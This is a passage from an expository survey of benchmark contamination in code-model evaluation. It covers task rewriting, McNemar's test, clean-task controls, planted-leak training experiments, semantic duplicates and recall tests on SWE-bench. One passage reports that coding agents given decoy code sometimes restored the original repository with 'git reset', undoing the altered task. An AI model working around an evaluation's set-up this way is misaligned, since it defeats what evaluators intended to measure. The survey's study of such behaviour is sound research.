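Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, lowering them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it lowered the score as much as all four levels together. Rewording the issue did not change the scores of the two GPT models, so paraphrasing a benchmark's task descriptions is probably not enough to stop these models from benefiting from memory.

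Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak in their human-judged recall test. If memory inflates scores, the drop should be larger on those tasks. The large drop could also be a peculiarity of the model. Running Gemini on the other 200 tasks, which come from the same 12 projects, would have provided a control group and helped to settle this.

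The rewrite also increased the average number of actions the agents took per task, from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini. More than 80 per cent of the extra actions went into finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. One Django task concerns a method called `get_FOO_display`. With the original names, the agent searched for the method, found the right file and finished in 37 actions. After the rewrite, it took 217 actions to submit the same fix.

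In that example, the agent seems more likely to have got lost in the project than to have forgotten a fix. It also used nearly all of the 250 actions allowed per task. Some of the new failures may have happened because the agent ran out of actions, in which case a higher limit might have reduced the drop.

### Counting the tasks whose outcome changed

To check whether a drop like this could be due to chance, researchers can use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the tasks that the model solved in both versions or failed in both, because they don't favour either version. Let b be the number of tasks solved only in the original version and c the number solved only after the rewrite. If the rewrite made no difference, a changed outcome would be equally likely in either direction, so b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is:

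χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. When b + c is small, an exact calculation based on coin tosses is safer.

If the averages are treated as single runs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 234 of 500 tasks before the rewrite and 178 after it. That makes b − c equal to 56 but doesn't determine b or c individually. If the model lost 86 tasks and gained 30, χ² is 56² / 116, or 27. Even in the extreme case where the two sets of solved tasks don't overlap, b would be 234, c would be 178, and χ² would still be 7.6, so chance is a poor explanation for this drop.

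Badertdinov and colleagues point out that single agent runs can vary a lot, so some outcomes change even without a rewrite. If a model solves a task half the time, two runs on the same version will disagree half the time. These changes are equally likely in either direction, so they tend to cancel out in b − c, but they increase b + c, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) shows the value of repeating runs and of counting both right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become right. The models in the study judge whether two programs do the same thing. On two datasets, rewriting the code turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse for every model with results. On a third, GPT-OSS gained 0.31 points in one run but lost an average of 1.58 points over three runs.

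McNemar's test can only rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between b and c. If the rewrite made the tasks harder, b would exceed c even for a model that had never seen the tasks.

### Rewriting new tasks as a control

To measure the added difficulty, researchers can apply the same rewrite to clean tasks, where there should be no memory to remove. Subtracting the drop on clean tasks from the drop on leaked ones gives a difference in differences. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4-mini with 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all newer than the model. It solved 17.27 per cent of them, or 19 tasks, both before and after the full rewrite:

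(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

The control is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the rewrite doesn't make tasks harder, which would mean that the whole 11.2 points came from familiarity. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24 per cent of the tasks it had been solving. If added difficulty alone had caused that loss, the expected loss in the control would be only four or five of 19 tasks at the same rate, or about six assuming an equal change in the odds of success.

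A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that in one run, five of the control tasks went from solved to failed and five went the other way. The net change would be zero, with a standard error of √10 / 110, or 2.9 points, so the 95 per cent interval would extend about six tasks either way. With 86 losses and 30 gains on SWE-bench Verified, as in the example above, the interval for the difference in differences would run from about 4 to 18 points. Averaging several runs would narrow that interval, but the control covers only one model. Showing whether the rewrite adds difficulty would take several hundred new tasks, or easier ones.

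The control projects may also have been less familiar to the model than Django. After the rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini used 76 per cent more actions on SWE-bench Verified and 8 per cent more on the control tasks. The rewrite evidently removed something that had helped the model on the older benchmark and was mostly missing for the new tasks. That could equally have been memory of the fixes or general knowledge of where things are in Django. Chen and colleagues noticed that, within the control set, the number of actions rose more in widely used, long-established projects, which supports the general-knowledge explanation.

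A better control would use new tasks from the same 12 projects as SWE-bench. The model would know the projects but not the fixes, so the difference in differences would come closer to isolating the effect of the leaked solutions.

### A second comparison, with Java bugs

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues made a similar comparison in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), using two collections of Java bugs. Defects4J is old and widely used, while GitBug-Java contains bugs from January to October 2023. They kept the rewrites natural, for example by replacing names with synonyms or turning one kind of loop into another. They gave each model every version of each bug ten times. The table shows the change in average success rate for the three models they tested on both collections.

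| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java | GitBug-Java bugs counted | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points | +0.3 points | 37 | 5.2 points |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 points | +1.8 points | 17 | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.8 points | −8.7 points | 15 | −2.9 points |

For the two stronger models, the results fit a leak of moderate size. These models solved more than half of the newer bugs that the comparison counted, so their scores on those bugs could have been much lower. GPT-4o-mini's result points in the opposite direction. None of the three estimates is precise, because there were so few newer bugs. Some of the fixes for those bugs may also have been in the training data, since De Koning and colleagues put the models' training cutoffs at October or November 2023. That would make the measured difference too small.

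The selection of bugs also exaggerates the drops. A bug counted only if the model had solved it at least once in its original form. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each bug on any attempt, whichever version it sees. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 per cent, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Among bugs that pass this filter, the average success rate on the original version is 10 / 0.65, or about 15 per cent, but on the rewritten version it is still 10 per cent, a drop of about 5 points that the rewrite did not cause.

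This bias is largest for weak models, because many of their successes are lucky. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9 to 6.1 per cent on Defects4J. If all the bugs were equally hard for it, the filter alone would produce about 6 of those 8 points. The bias should be smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved most of its bugs reliably. Counting every bug that a model solved at least once in either version would avoid the bias.

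De Koning and colleagues also looked at how predictable each original file was to the four open models they tested. High predictability can be a sign that a model saw the file in training. After rewriting, all four models' scores fell most on the most predictable files, as expected if the models had relied on memory. But for three of them, the drop grew again on the least predictable files, so rewriting also lowers scores on code that a model predicts poorly.

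### How a rewrite changes difficulty

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder a task can become while its tests still give the same results. The researchers rewrote SWE-bench Verified so that agents would have to read more files. They routed each import through a chain of four extra files, hid the file that needs fixing behind a module with its old name, placed near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8 to 49.8 per cent, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

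This 17-point drop is larger than any in Chen and colleagues' study, but Li and colleagues don't present it as a measure of memory. They wanted to make the tasks harder, and a model with no memory of SWE-bench would probably score lower too. SchrodingerRepo's validity checks could not have detected this kind of added difficulty, because the programs still behave as before.

Renaming can make code harder to understand, not just harder to recognize. A programmer who has never seen Django learns something from the name `QuerySet` and may be misled by `LedgerSuite`. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *When Names Disappear* by asking models to predict a program's output, which depends only on what the code does. On 37 complex Python classes, DeepSeek V3 was right 90.0 per cent of the time with the original names, 89.8 per cent when medical terms replaced them, and only 69.3 per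 cent when the new names were strings of easily confused characters. Both versions remove the familiar names, so the 20-point difference must come mainly from how hard the new names are to read.

Le and colleagues also found direct signs of memory. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On programs from LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with confusing names and three times with misleading names. Familiar names seem to trigger some recall, but a drop in score after renaming can come from both lost recall and confusion over the new names.

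Changing a task's wording can affect a model's score more than leaking the task does. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 7B to add two numbers, using seven phrasings of the question. Before any further training, the model did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". They then simulated a leak by training it on 700 of 1,000 sums. For numbers of several lengths, the trained model did better on unseen sums in some phrasings than on leaked sums in others. A researcher who rewords leaked sums could therefore miss the leak if the new phrasing is easier, or overestimate its effect if the phrasing is harder.

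Milder code changes have smaller effects. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro using random selections from 14 kinds of change, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables and adding code that never runs. They ran each agent repeatedly on both versions to separate the effect of the rewrite from ordinary variation between runs. Across 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, the pass rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was significant in only six.

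Memory could still play a large part despite these small drops, because the changes left the names of files, classes and functions in place. The drops are similar to the modest effects of reordering and rewriting code in SchrodingerRepo. They also varied with the agent program. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models on SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent, but the most affected with OpenCode. The model has the same memory in both cases, so the difference must come from how the agent works, or from chance.

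A rewritten task is a poor test of memory if the agent can retrieve the original version from the project's history. Some of the changes added unused code containing words from the issue, as decoys for an agent searching the project. When these decoys were in many files, agents often noticed and restored the original repository, for instance with `git reset`. Mahmud and colleagues therefore limited the decoys to about ten files at a time.

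### Measuring sensitivity to altered prompts

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used rewriting to look for memorization in 8 open models across 19 benchmarks. They made five altered versions of each prompt, each further from the original than the last. For tasks described in English, a language model paraphrased the text. For tasks that start from code, they gave random names to more and more variables. Each model answered every version three times. If m₀ is its average performance on the original and m₁ to m₅ are its averages on the altered versions, its sensitivity is the largest fall from one version to the next:

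sensitivity = max (mₖ − mₖ₊₁), for k = 0 to 4

The idea is that a model relying on memory fails suddenly once a prompt no longer looks familiar, while one relying on understanding declines gradually. A model whose average scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.6. A model that declines from 0.9 to 0.3 in five equal steps loses as much overall, but its sensitivity is 0.12.

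| Benchmark or type of task | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| APPS, for StarCoder2 | about 0.8 |
| Most code-writing benchmarks, for most models | below 0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| ConDefects (bug repair) | about 0.7 |
| Defects4J (bug repair) | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| CVEFixes (security flaws) | below 0.1 |
| Summarizing code | below 0.3 |

StarCoder2's result on APPS is consistent with a known leak, because its training data included that benchmark. But the data also included CodeContests, another of the 19 benchmarks, and its result on that benchmark did not stand out.

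The results for bug repair are harder to explain by memorization. Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes leaked, yet both have low sensitivity. ConDefects has the highest sensitivity of the repair benchmarks, although its creators built it to avoid leaked bugs. Djiré and colleagues take the low values as a sign that models have learned general patterns from such code. They acknowledge that sensitivity may also be low because models have seen these bugs so often that they recognize them even in altered form, and that high sensitivity can come from a lack of knowledge instead of memorization.

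The formula also turns random variation into sensitivity, because it takes the largest of five falls. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a task right, whatever the wording, and each answer is marked right or wrong. With three independent answers per version, its expected sensitivity is about 0.5, as high as many of the values for writing tests. Djiré and colleagues used settings that make answers less random, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A model that fails every version, however, has a sensitivity of zero. Interpreting sensitivity scores therefore requires the pass rates and a control set of clean tasks, and the scores can't be converted into points of inflation.

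## Training models on a deliberately planted leak

Rewriting a task may make it harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the tasks unchanged and altering the training data instead. They randomly split a benchmark in half and train two copies of the same model, one with the first half in its training data and one without. Then they test both copies on both halves. The second copy's results show how the model would have scored without the leak.

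This is firmer evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of existing models. Chance alone decides which tasks leak, so the leaked tasks are no easier or more popular than the others except by luck. Even that luck mostly cancels out, because both copies attempt the same tasks. The experiment yields two figures:

lift on seen tasks = leaked copy's score on the seen half − clean copy's score on the seen half

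lift on unseen tasks = leaked copy's score on the unseen half − clean copy's score on the unseen half

A study of a single finished model can't measure the second lift, because it uses the unseen tasks as its baseline.

The starting model does not have to be free of leaks. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) planted questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in a model that might already have been trained on them. Any earlier exposure affects both the copy with the planted questions and the copy without them, so the difference between their scores still measures the effect of the additional exposure. This effect may be smaller than that of all the leaks together if the earlier ones had already raised the score.

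### How common semantic duplicates are

Exact copies are the easiest leak to plant, but much of what leaks in practice is reworded. Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on reworded test items raises scores on the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often such semantic duplicates occur when nobody plants them. They searched 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A program represented each text as a list of numbers and picked out the texts closest to each benchmark task. A language model then judged whether each of these texts posed the same task, or a more general one whose solution would also solve the benchmark task. A stronger model rechecked the accepted matches.

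They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76 per cent of 468 Codeforces problems. Olmo's developers had filtered their data for benchmark items, as most developers do. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed:

| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
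| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters fail because most of these pairs have little text in common. In 63 per cent of the Codeforces pairs and 43 per cent of the MBPP pairs, the problems had different statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. A solution to the second also solves the first if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1. Many programmers would call this a textbook exercise rather than a leak, so the figure of "100 per cent of MBPP" does not mean that Olmo's data contained MBPP's answers in any ordinary sense.

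The MBPP figure is also more reliable than the Codeforces one. Among the 0.1 per cent of texts closest to an MBPP task, about 40 per cent were duplicates of it, far more than the judge's errors could explain. Codeforces had only 1,150 confirmed pairs, about three per affected problem out of a few hundred candidates each. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about as many. The hand-checked sample was too small to rule that out, although the second check should have removed many false alarms. Other errors make the figure too low. The judge missed about 30 per cent of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, and the search skipped 99 per cent of the pretraining data.

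### Planting copies and duplicates of MBPP

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on one half of MBPP, about 210 tasks. One run used exact copies. Another used semantic duplicates, for which Claude Opus 4.5 had reworded the descriptions and written different solutions that passed the same tests. A third used the non-duplicate training texts closest to MBPP's tasks, to check whether practice on similar material alone raises scores. The table shows average pass rates over eight attempts per task, with standard errors. HumanEval serves as a *control benchmark*, a test of the same skill from which no items were planted.

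| Extra training | Seen half of MBPP | Unseen half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.4% ± 3.4 | 55.3% ± 3.9 |
| Exact copies | 63.0% ± 3.3 | 48.8% ± 3.5 | 49.2% ± 3.9 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% ± 3.4 | 53.6% ± 3.4 | 67.0% ± 3.7 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | | 48.8% ± 3.5 | 53.1% ± 3.9 |

Training on exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on seen tasks and 2.4 on unseen tasks. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on seen tasks and 7.2 on unseen tasks. If the scores are independent, each gain has a standard error of almost 5 points, so only the 16.6-point gain is clearly more than chance. The standard error is probably too large for the unseen tasks, since the model attempted the same ones before and after training. But the standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which could be considerable with so few tasks.

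The untrained model's single score, 46.4 per cent, is the baseline for both halves, so the lift on seen tasks includes any accidental difference in difficulty between the halves. The untrained model also had no extra practice. Compared with the run on similar texts, training on semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen tasks by 4.8 points, and training on exact copies did not raise it.

The starting model's training data already contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP task, so the experiment measures the effect of additional, concentrated exposure to leaked tasks.

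### Why the gap misses part of the inflation

The usual estimate of inflation, f × (p_leaked − p_clean), assumes that the leak does nothing for the clean tasks. If it does help with them, the estimate needs a second term. With q for the model's score without the leak, the same for both halves:

inflation = f × (p_leaked − p_clean) + (p_clean − q)

The second term is the lift on unseen tasks. Half of MBPP leaked in this experiment, so f, the leaked share, is 0.5:

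| | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between seen and unseen tasks | 14.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Inflation estimated from the gap | 7.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Lift on unseen tasks | 2.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Actual rise in the overall score | 9.5 points | 8.0 points |

The gap accounts for three quarters of the rise for exact copies but about a tenth for semantic duplicates. With semantic duplicates, a researcher who compared the finished model's scores on the two halves would conclude that the leak had almost no effect. The 8.0 points have a standard error of about 4, so the true share could be quite different.

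This problem gets worse the more closely the clean set matches the original benchmark. Training on the leak should raise scores on a closely matched retro-holdout more than on a loosely related test. Close matching removes differences in difficulty, but the gap between the benchmark and retro-holdout scores then leaves out whatever the model learned from the leak about that type of task.

Spiesberger and colleagues found much clearer evidence of this with 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark without code. Training Olmo on exact copies of half of them raised its score from 66.0 per cent to 87.9 on the seen half and 87.3 on the unseen half, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

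They also used MuSR for a test at what they estimate to be a realistic rate of duplicates. Each model had two copies, one fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples and one on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries. This is the full design, with equal amounts of training for both copies. After ten passes through the data, the results were as follows:

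| Model | Lift on seen items | Lift on unseen items | Rise in overall score | Inflation estimated from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 14.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 11.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 13.4 points | 1.5 points |

The lift on unseen items was statistically significant for all three models, though part of Olmo's lift came from the clean copy's score falling between the fifth and tenth passes. The values in the last column are between a ninth and a quarter of the true rise.

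It is doubtful whether these results carry over to code. A single program generates all of MuSR's mysteries from the same kind of logic tree, with branches for means, motive and opportunity. A model can learn that scheme from half the mysteries and apply it to the rest, but MBPP's tasks don't share a scheme.

The "realistic" rate is also questionable. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data, so they used MBPP to estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given task. At that rate, duplicates of the 257 tasks in MBPP's cleaned-up test set would make up about a tenth of all training examples, unless many examples duplicate several tasks at once. Rates for harder benchmarks are surely lower.

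### Inflation or learning

If a model trained on the leaked tasks also does better on tasks it has never seen, it may have become a better programmer. Strictly defined, inflation includes this improvement, because the model would not have had it without the leak. But someone choosing a model for their own work wants to know how much of the gain would disappear on other tasks, which a control benchmark helps to measure.

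Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks seems to have led to plain memorization. Scores on the seen tasks rose by 16.6 points, while the HumanEval score fell by 6.1 points, a drop that could be chance. With semantic duplicates, the HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent. That 11.7-point rise is larger than the gain on either half of MBPP, so there is no sign that the benefit was confined to MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains that reach a benchmark's unseen items but not related benchmarks "shallow generalization". The MuSR results fit that description, but the MBPP results do not, as they acknowledge.

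Olmo may have picked up better coding habits from the alternative solutions, regardless of whether the tasks came from MBPP. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote these solutions and was told to put an explanatory comment above every line. The run on similar texts can't rule out this explanation, because those texts came from Olmo's own training data rather than from Claude. A better control would have Claude write commented solutions to new problems that resemble neither benchmark. If HumanEval scores rose just as much, the gain would be due to the teacher rather than the duplicates. The choice of teacher certainly mattered on MuSR, where a shorter run on exact copies brought Olmo to 87.1 per cent with reasoning written by Claude and 82.5 per cent with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini.

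A control benchmark can also mislead in the other direction, by being too hard to show an improvement. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo scored 28 per cent when random guessing would give about 24. The score stayed flat after training, but on a test this hard it would probably have stayed flat even if Olmo's reasoning had improved. For code, HumanEval is a better control because the model starts near the middle of the scale. However, some HumanEval problems may be so similar to MBPP problems that training on duplicates of the MBPP ones helps the model solve them.

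### Leaks that fade and return

In the experiments above, the model took the test right after training on the leak. In a real model, a leak in the pretraining data is followed by a great deal more training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, reproduced that sequence on a small scale. They continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, code and mathematics. For one version of each model, they scattered five copies of the MBPP and GSM8K test sets through the first 2 billion tokens.

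Scores jumped when the models reached the planted items, more on MBPP than on GSM8K, and then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the leaked and clean copies showed no consistent difference. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both copies further on the benchmarks' official training problems, which contained no test items, and the difference returned. It was above 2 points in almost every case and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

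The type of further training seemed to matter. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the leaked copies had a larger advantage on MBPP but not on HumanEval. After reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its own successful attempts, they had an advantage on both. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turns part of the leaked material into general skill. They suspect this happened partly because the planted items were high quality and used exactly the same prompt as the test.

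The coding evidence for this is weak. With 500 MBPP test tasks and a pass rate of around a half, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about ±6 points, larger than any reported difference. For HumanEval it is about ±11 points. These margins also leave out variation between training runs. However, the difference went in the same direction for nearly every model and on both benchmarks, which supports the claim that the leak's effect returns. Testing only the pretrained model could miss that effect.

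### How much each copy adds

Training on more copies of a test item raises scores more, at least on the leaked items themselves. *When Benchmarks Leak* shows this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on one, three or five copies of each item. The table shows how much higher the model scored than a clean version of it on HumanEval, MMLU (a general-knowledge test) and TruthfulQA.

| Copies of each item | HumanEval, seen | MMLU, seen | MMLU, unseen | TruthfulQA, seen | TruthfulQA, unseen |
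|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 16 points | 11 points | 43 points | 43 points |
| 3 | 23 points | 35 points | 12 points | 51 points | 48 points |
| 5 | 36 points | 42 points | 9 points | 52 points | 47 points |

The HumanEval figures come without standard errors. If the test used all 164 problems, each figure would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise from one copy to five is probably real, but its exact shape is uncertain. The experiment had no separate result for unseen HumanEval problems, so it can't show how much of the 36 points was pure recall.

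On MMLU, the lift on seen items more than doubled between one and five copies, while the lift on unseen items stayed at around 10 points. The extra copies apparently helped the model memorize answers but taught it little more about the style of the test. The gap between seen and unseen items is therefore most misleading when the leaked items appear only a few times. With one copy, the gap on MMLU was 7 points, although the seen items had gained 16. On TruthfulQA, one copy raised scores on unseen items as much as on seen ones, probably because the model learned what kind of answer the benchmark counts as true.

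These models were trained on the leaked tasks in a short final stage. A copy has much less effect in pretraining. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained on data with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, most sharply at around 100 copies. The five copies that Kocyigit and Yildirim planted early in their run had no lasting effect until later training brought it out.

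Matton and colleagues found at least 43 copies of every HumanEval problem on GitHub, which falls between the five and 100 copies planted in these experiments. This suggests that ordinary training data could contain enough copies of a famous benchmark to inflate scores. The experiments don't give a reliable estimate of how much, because they used different models and tests, and developers remove many duplicate files before training.

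### Paired and unpaired leaks

A benchmark task has two parts, a description and a solution, and they may leak together or apart. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, distinguished four cases:

- Input only: the model saw the description but not the solution.
- Output only: it saw the solution but not the description.
- Unpaired: it saw both, but in separate places.
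- Paired: it saw the description and the solution together.

Yang and colleagues planted all four kinds of leak in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two older models with about 125 and 150 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. The tasks were writing code, translating it between programming languages and summarizing it. After pretraining, the models went through up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning on as many as 100,000 clean examples, and none of the leaks then made a significant difference. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, however, the paired leak raised GPT-2's BLEU score for writing Python code from 4.0 to 7.2 out of 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference solution. The relative gain is 77 per cent, but both scores are very poor.

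LLaMA and StarCoder were too large to retrain, so Yang and colleagues tested them on code already in their training data instead of planting a leak. They compared scores on sets of 100 original samples with scores on versions in which they had changed some of the names. Only the paired samples scored significantly higher than their altered versions, by an average of 13 per cent in BLEU. On writing Java code, for instance, LLaMA scored 35.2 on the original samples and 30.8 on the altered ones.

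Changing names can make code harder to understand, but scores hardly moved when Yang and colleagues altered samples from the other kinds of leak in the same way. The advantage of paired samples therefore probably comes from memory.

The conclusion that only paired leaks matter is less secure. For the large models, the study tested unpaired leaks only on translation, and paired leaks only on writing and summarizing code, because the training data contained few suitable samples for the other combinations. The difference between paired and unpaired leaks could therefore be a difference between tasks. The significance test also compared five repeated runs on the same 100 samples, so it shows that the result is stable across runs, but not that it would hold for other samples. And BLEU, unlike a pass rate, measures similarity to the reference solution, so a memorized solution may raise BLEU more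 than it raises the pass rate.

If the finding holds for repair tasks, it matters where a SWE-bench fix leaked. A later copy of the project's code contains the fix without the bug report, which is an output-only leak. A pull request that quotes the issue and shows the change is a paired leak. Output-only leaks are far more common, but paired leaks might raise the score more.

### From planted leaks to commercial models

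None of these experiments planted a repair task. Their coding tasks are mostly short functions, so a model only has to remember a few lines. A model that remembers the gold patch for a repair task can skip the diagnosis, but it must still find the right file and make the edit. A planted leak could have a smaller effect on repair tasks than on HumanEval, because the agent has more steps to get wrong. It could also have a larger effect, because a model not trained on the leak would fail more of the tasks.

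Model size also makes it hard to apply these results to leading commercial models. The models whose pass rates were measured after a planted leak had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Larger models tend to memorize more from the same number of copies, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the gain limited to the leaked mathematics benchmark grew with model size. But a leading model may already solve nearly every MBPP task without a leak, in which case a leak could raise its score only slightly.

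Planting a leak this way probably exaggerates its effect, because ten passes over a few hundred benchmark items at the end of training leave a much stronger trace than the same items scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data. The closest real equivalent is a developer who fine-tunes a model on exercises that include duplicates of a benchmark, just before testing it on that benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found such a case in Olmo 3, whose reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which its developers reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during reinforcement learning, but nobody had trained a second copy without the puzzles, so the leak's share of that 4.5-point gain cannot be determined.

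## Testing whether models can recall the leaked tasks

Every comparison of leaked and clean tasks depends on labeling the tasks correctly. Researchers usually infer the labels from dates, searches of training data or a project's history, and wrong labels shrink the measured gap. Recall tests check the labels by prompting the model, as BenchChecker's repository test does for whole projects. Researchers leave a detail of the task out of the prompt and see whether the model supplies it. If the detail is too specific to guess, a correct answer is strong evidence that the task, or something written about it, was in the training data. A wrong answer proves little, because a model can learn from a task without being able to reproduce it. Recall tests are therefore better at confirming that a set of tasks leaked than at confirming that it is clean.

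Recall tests also do not measure inflation, because the same recall rate can occur with different amounts of inflation. Suppose a model can recall the fixes for 18 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and solves all of those tasks. If it would have solved 70 per cent of them without the leak, the leak added 0.18 × 30, or 5.4 points, to its score. If it would have solved only 20 per cent of them, the leak added 14.4 points.

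### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed fixing. The models saw no code and no list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76 per cent of its answers correct.

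Models can give some of these answers without remembering the task, because about 27 per cent of the Verified issues reveal the path, for instance in an import statement. Liang and colleagues therefore also scored the models excluding those issues, and tested them on other sets of tasks. The averages in the table are calculated from the percentages in their charts.

| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without issues that give the path away |
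|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects (217) | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects (245) | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The abstract gives 53 per cent as the highest score on the outside projects, but the chart shows scores of up to 56 per cent. Scores were even lower on two other sets of tasks, one in C# and one with instructions of only about 15 tokens, but those tasks differ too much from SWE-bench for their scores to be evidence about leaks.

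Liang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the models memorised particular tasks and are biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. The table supports the first explanation better than the second. If the models were biased towards the 12 projects, they should also have done better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from NumPy, pandas or PyTorch, but on average they did equally well on both. The large drop, from 64 to 50 per cent, was between older and newer issues from the same projects.

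Factors other than task memory could also explain that drop. Programmers move and add files, so a model may know a project's older layout better than its current one. The newer set may also contain a different mix of the 12 projects. OpenAI screened the Verified tasks for clarity, but that cannot explain much of the drop, because scores were almost as high on the unscreened SWE-bench tasks.

A fairer comparison would use older fixes from the same projects that never entered the benchmark. Yang, Qin and colleagues came close by matching pairs of fixes from the same project, made at most a year apart. In those pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on Verified tasks, but the margin of error included zero. In the data from Liang and colleagues, it scored 20 points higher on Verified tasks than on newer issues. The two tests differ in other ways, such as the three guesses that Yang, Qin and colleagues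 allowed, but part of the 20-point gap probably reflects the age of the tasks.

### Remembering the code or remembering the fix

In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight of the models to write them. The prompt included the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They scored each answer by the share of its five-token sequences that also appeared in the fixed code. Claude 4 Opus scored highest, with 34.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7 on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2 on newer issues and 13.9 on outside projects.

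Most lines of a function are usually the same before and after a fix, so a model can score well by remembering the project's old code. Liang and colleagues therefore checked whether each answer was closer to the fixed version or the buggy one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version, by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. On newer issues, six of the eight models wrote functions closer to the buggy version. The models could read the issue description in both cases, so working out the fix from it does not easily explain the difference.

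This is better evidence than the file test that the models remember the fixes. It does not show where they learned them, because any later copy of the project also contains the fixed function.

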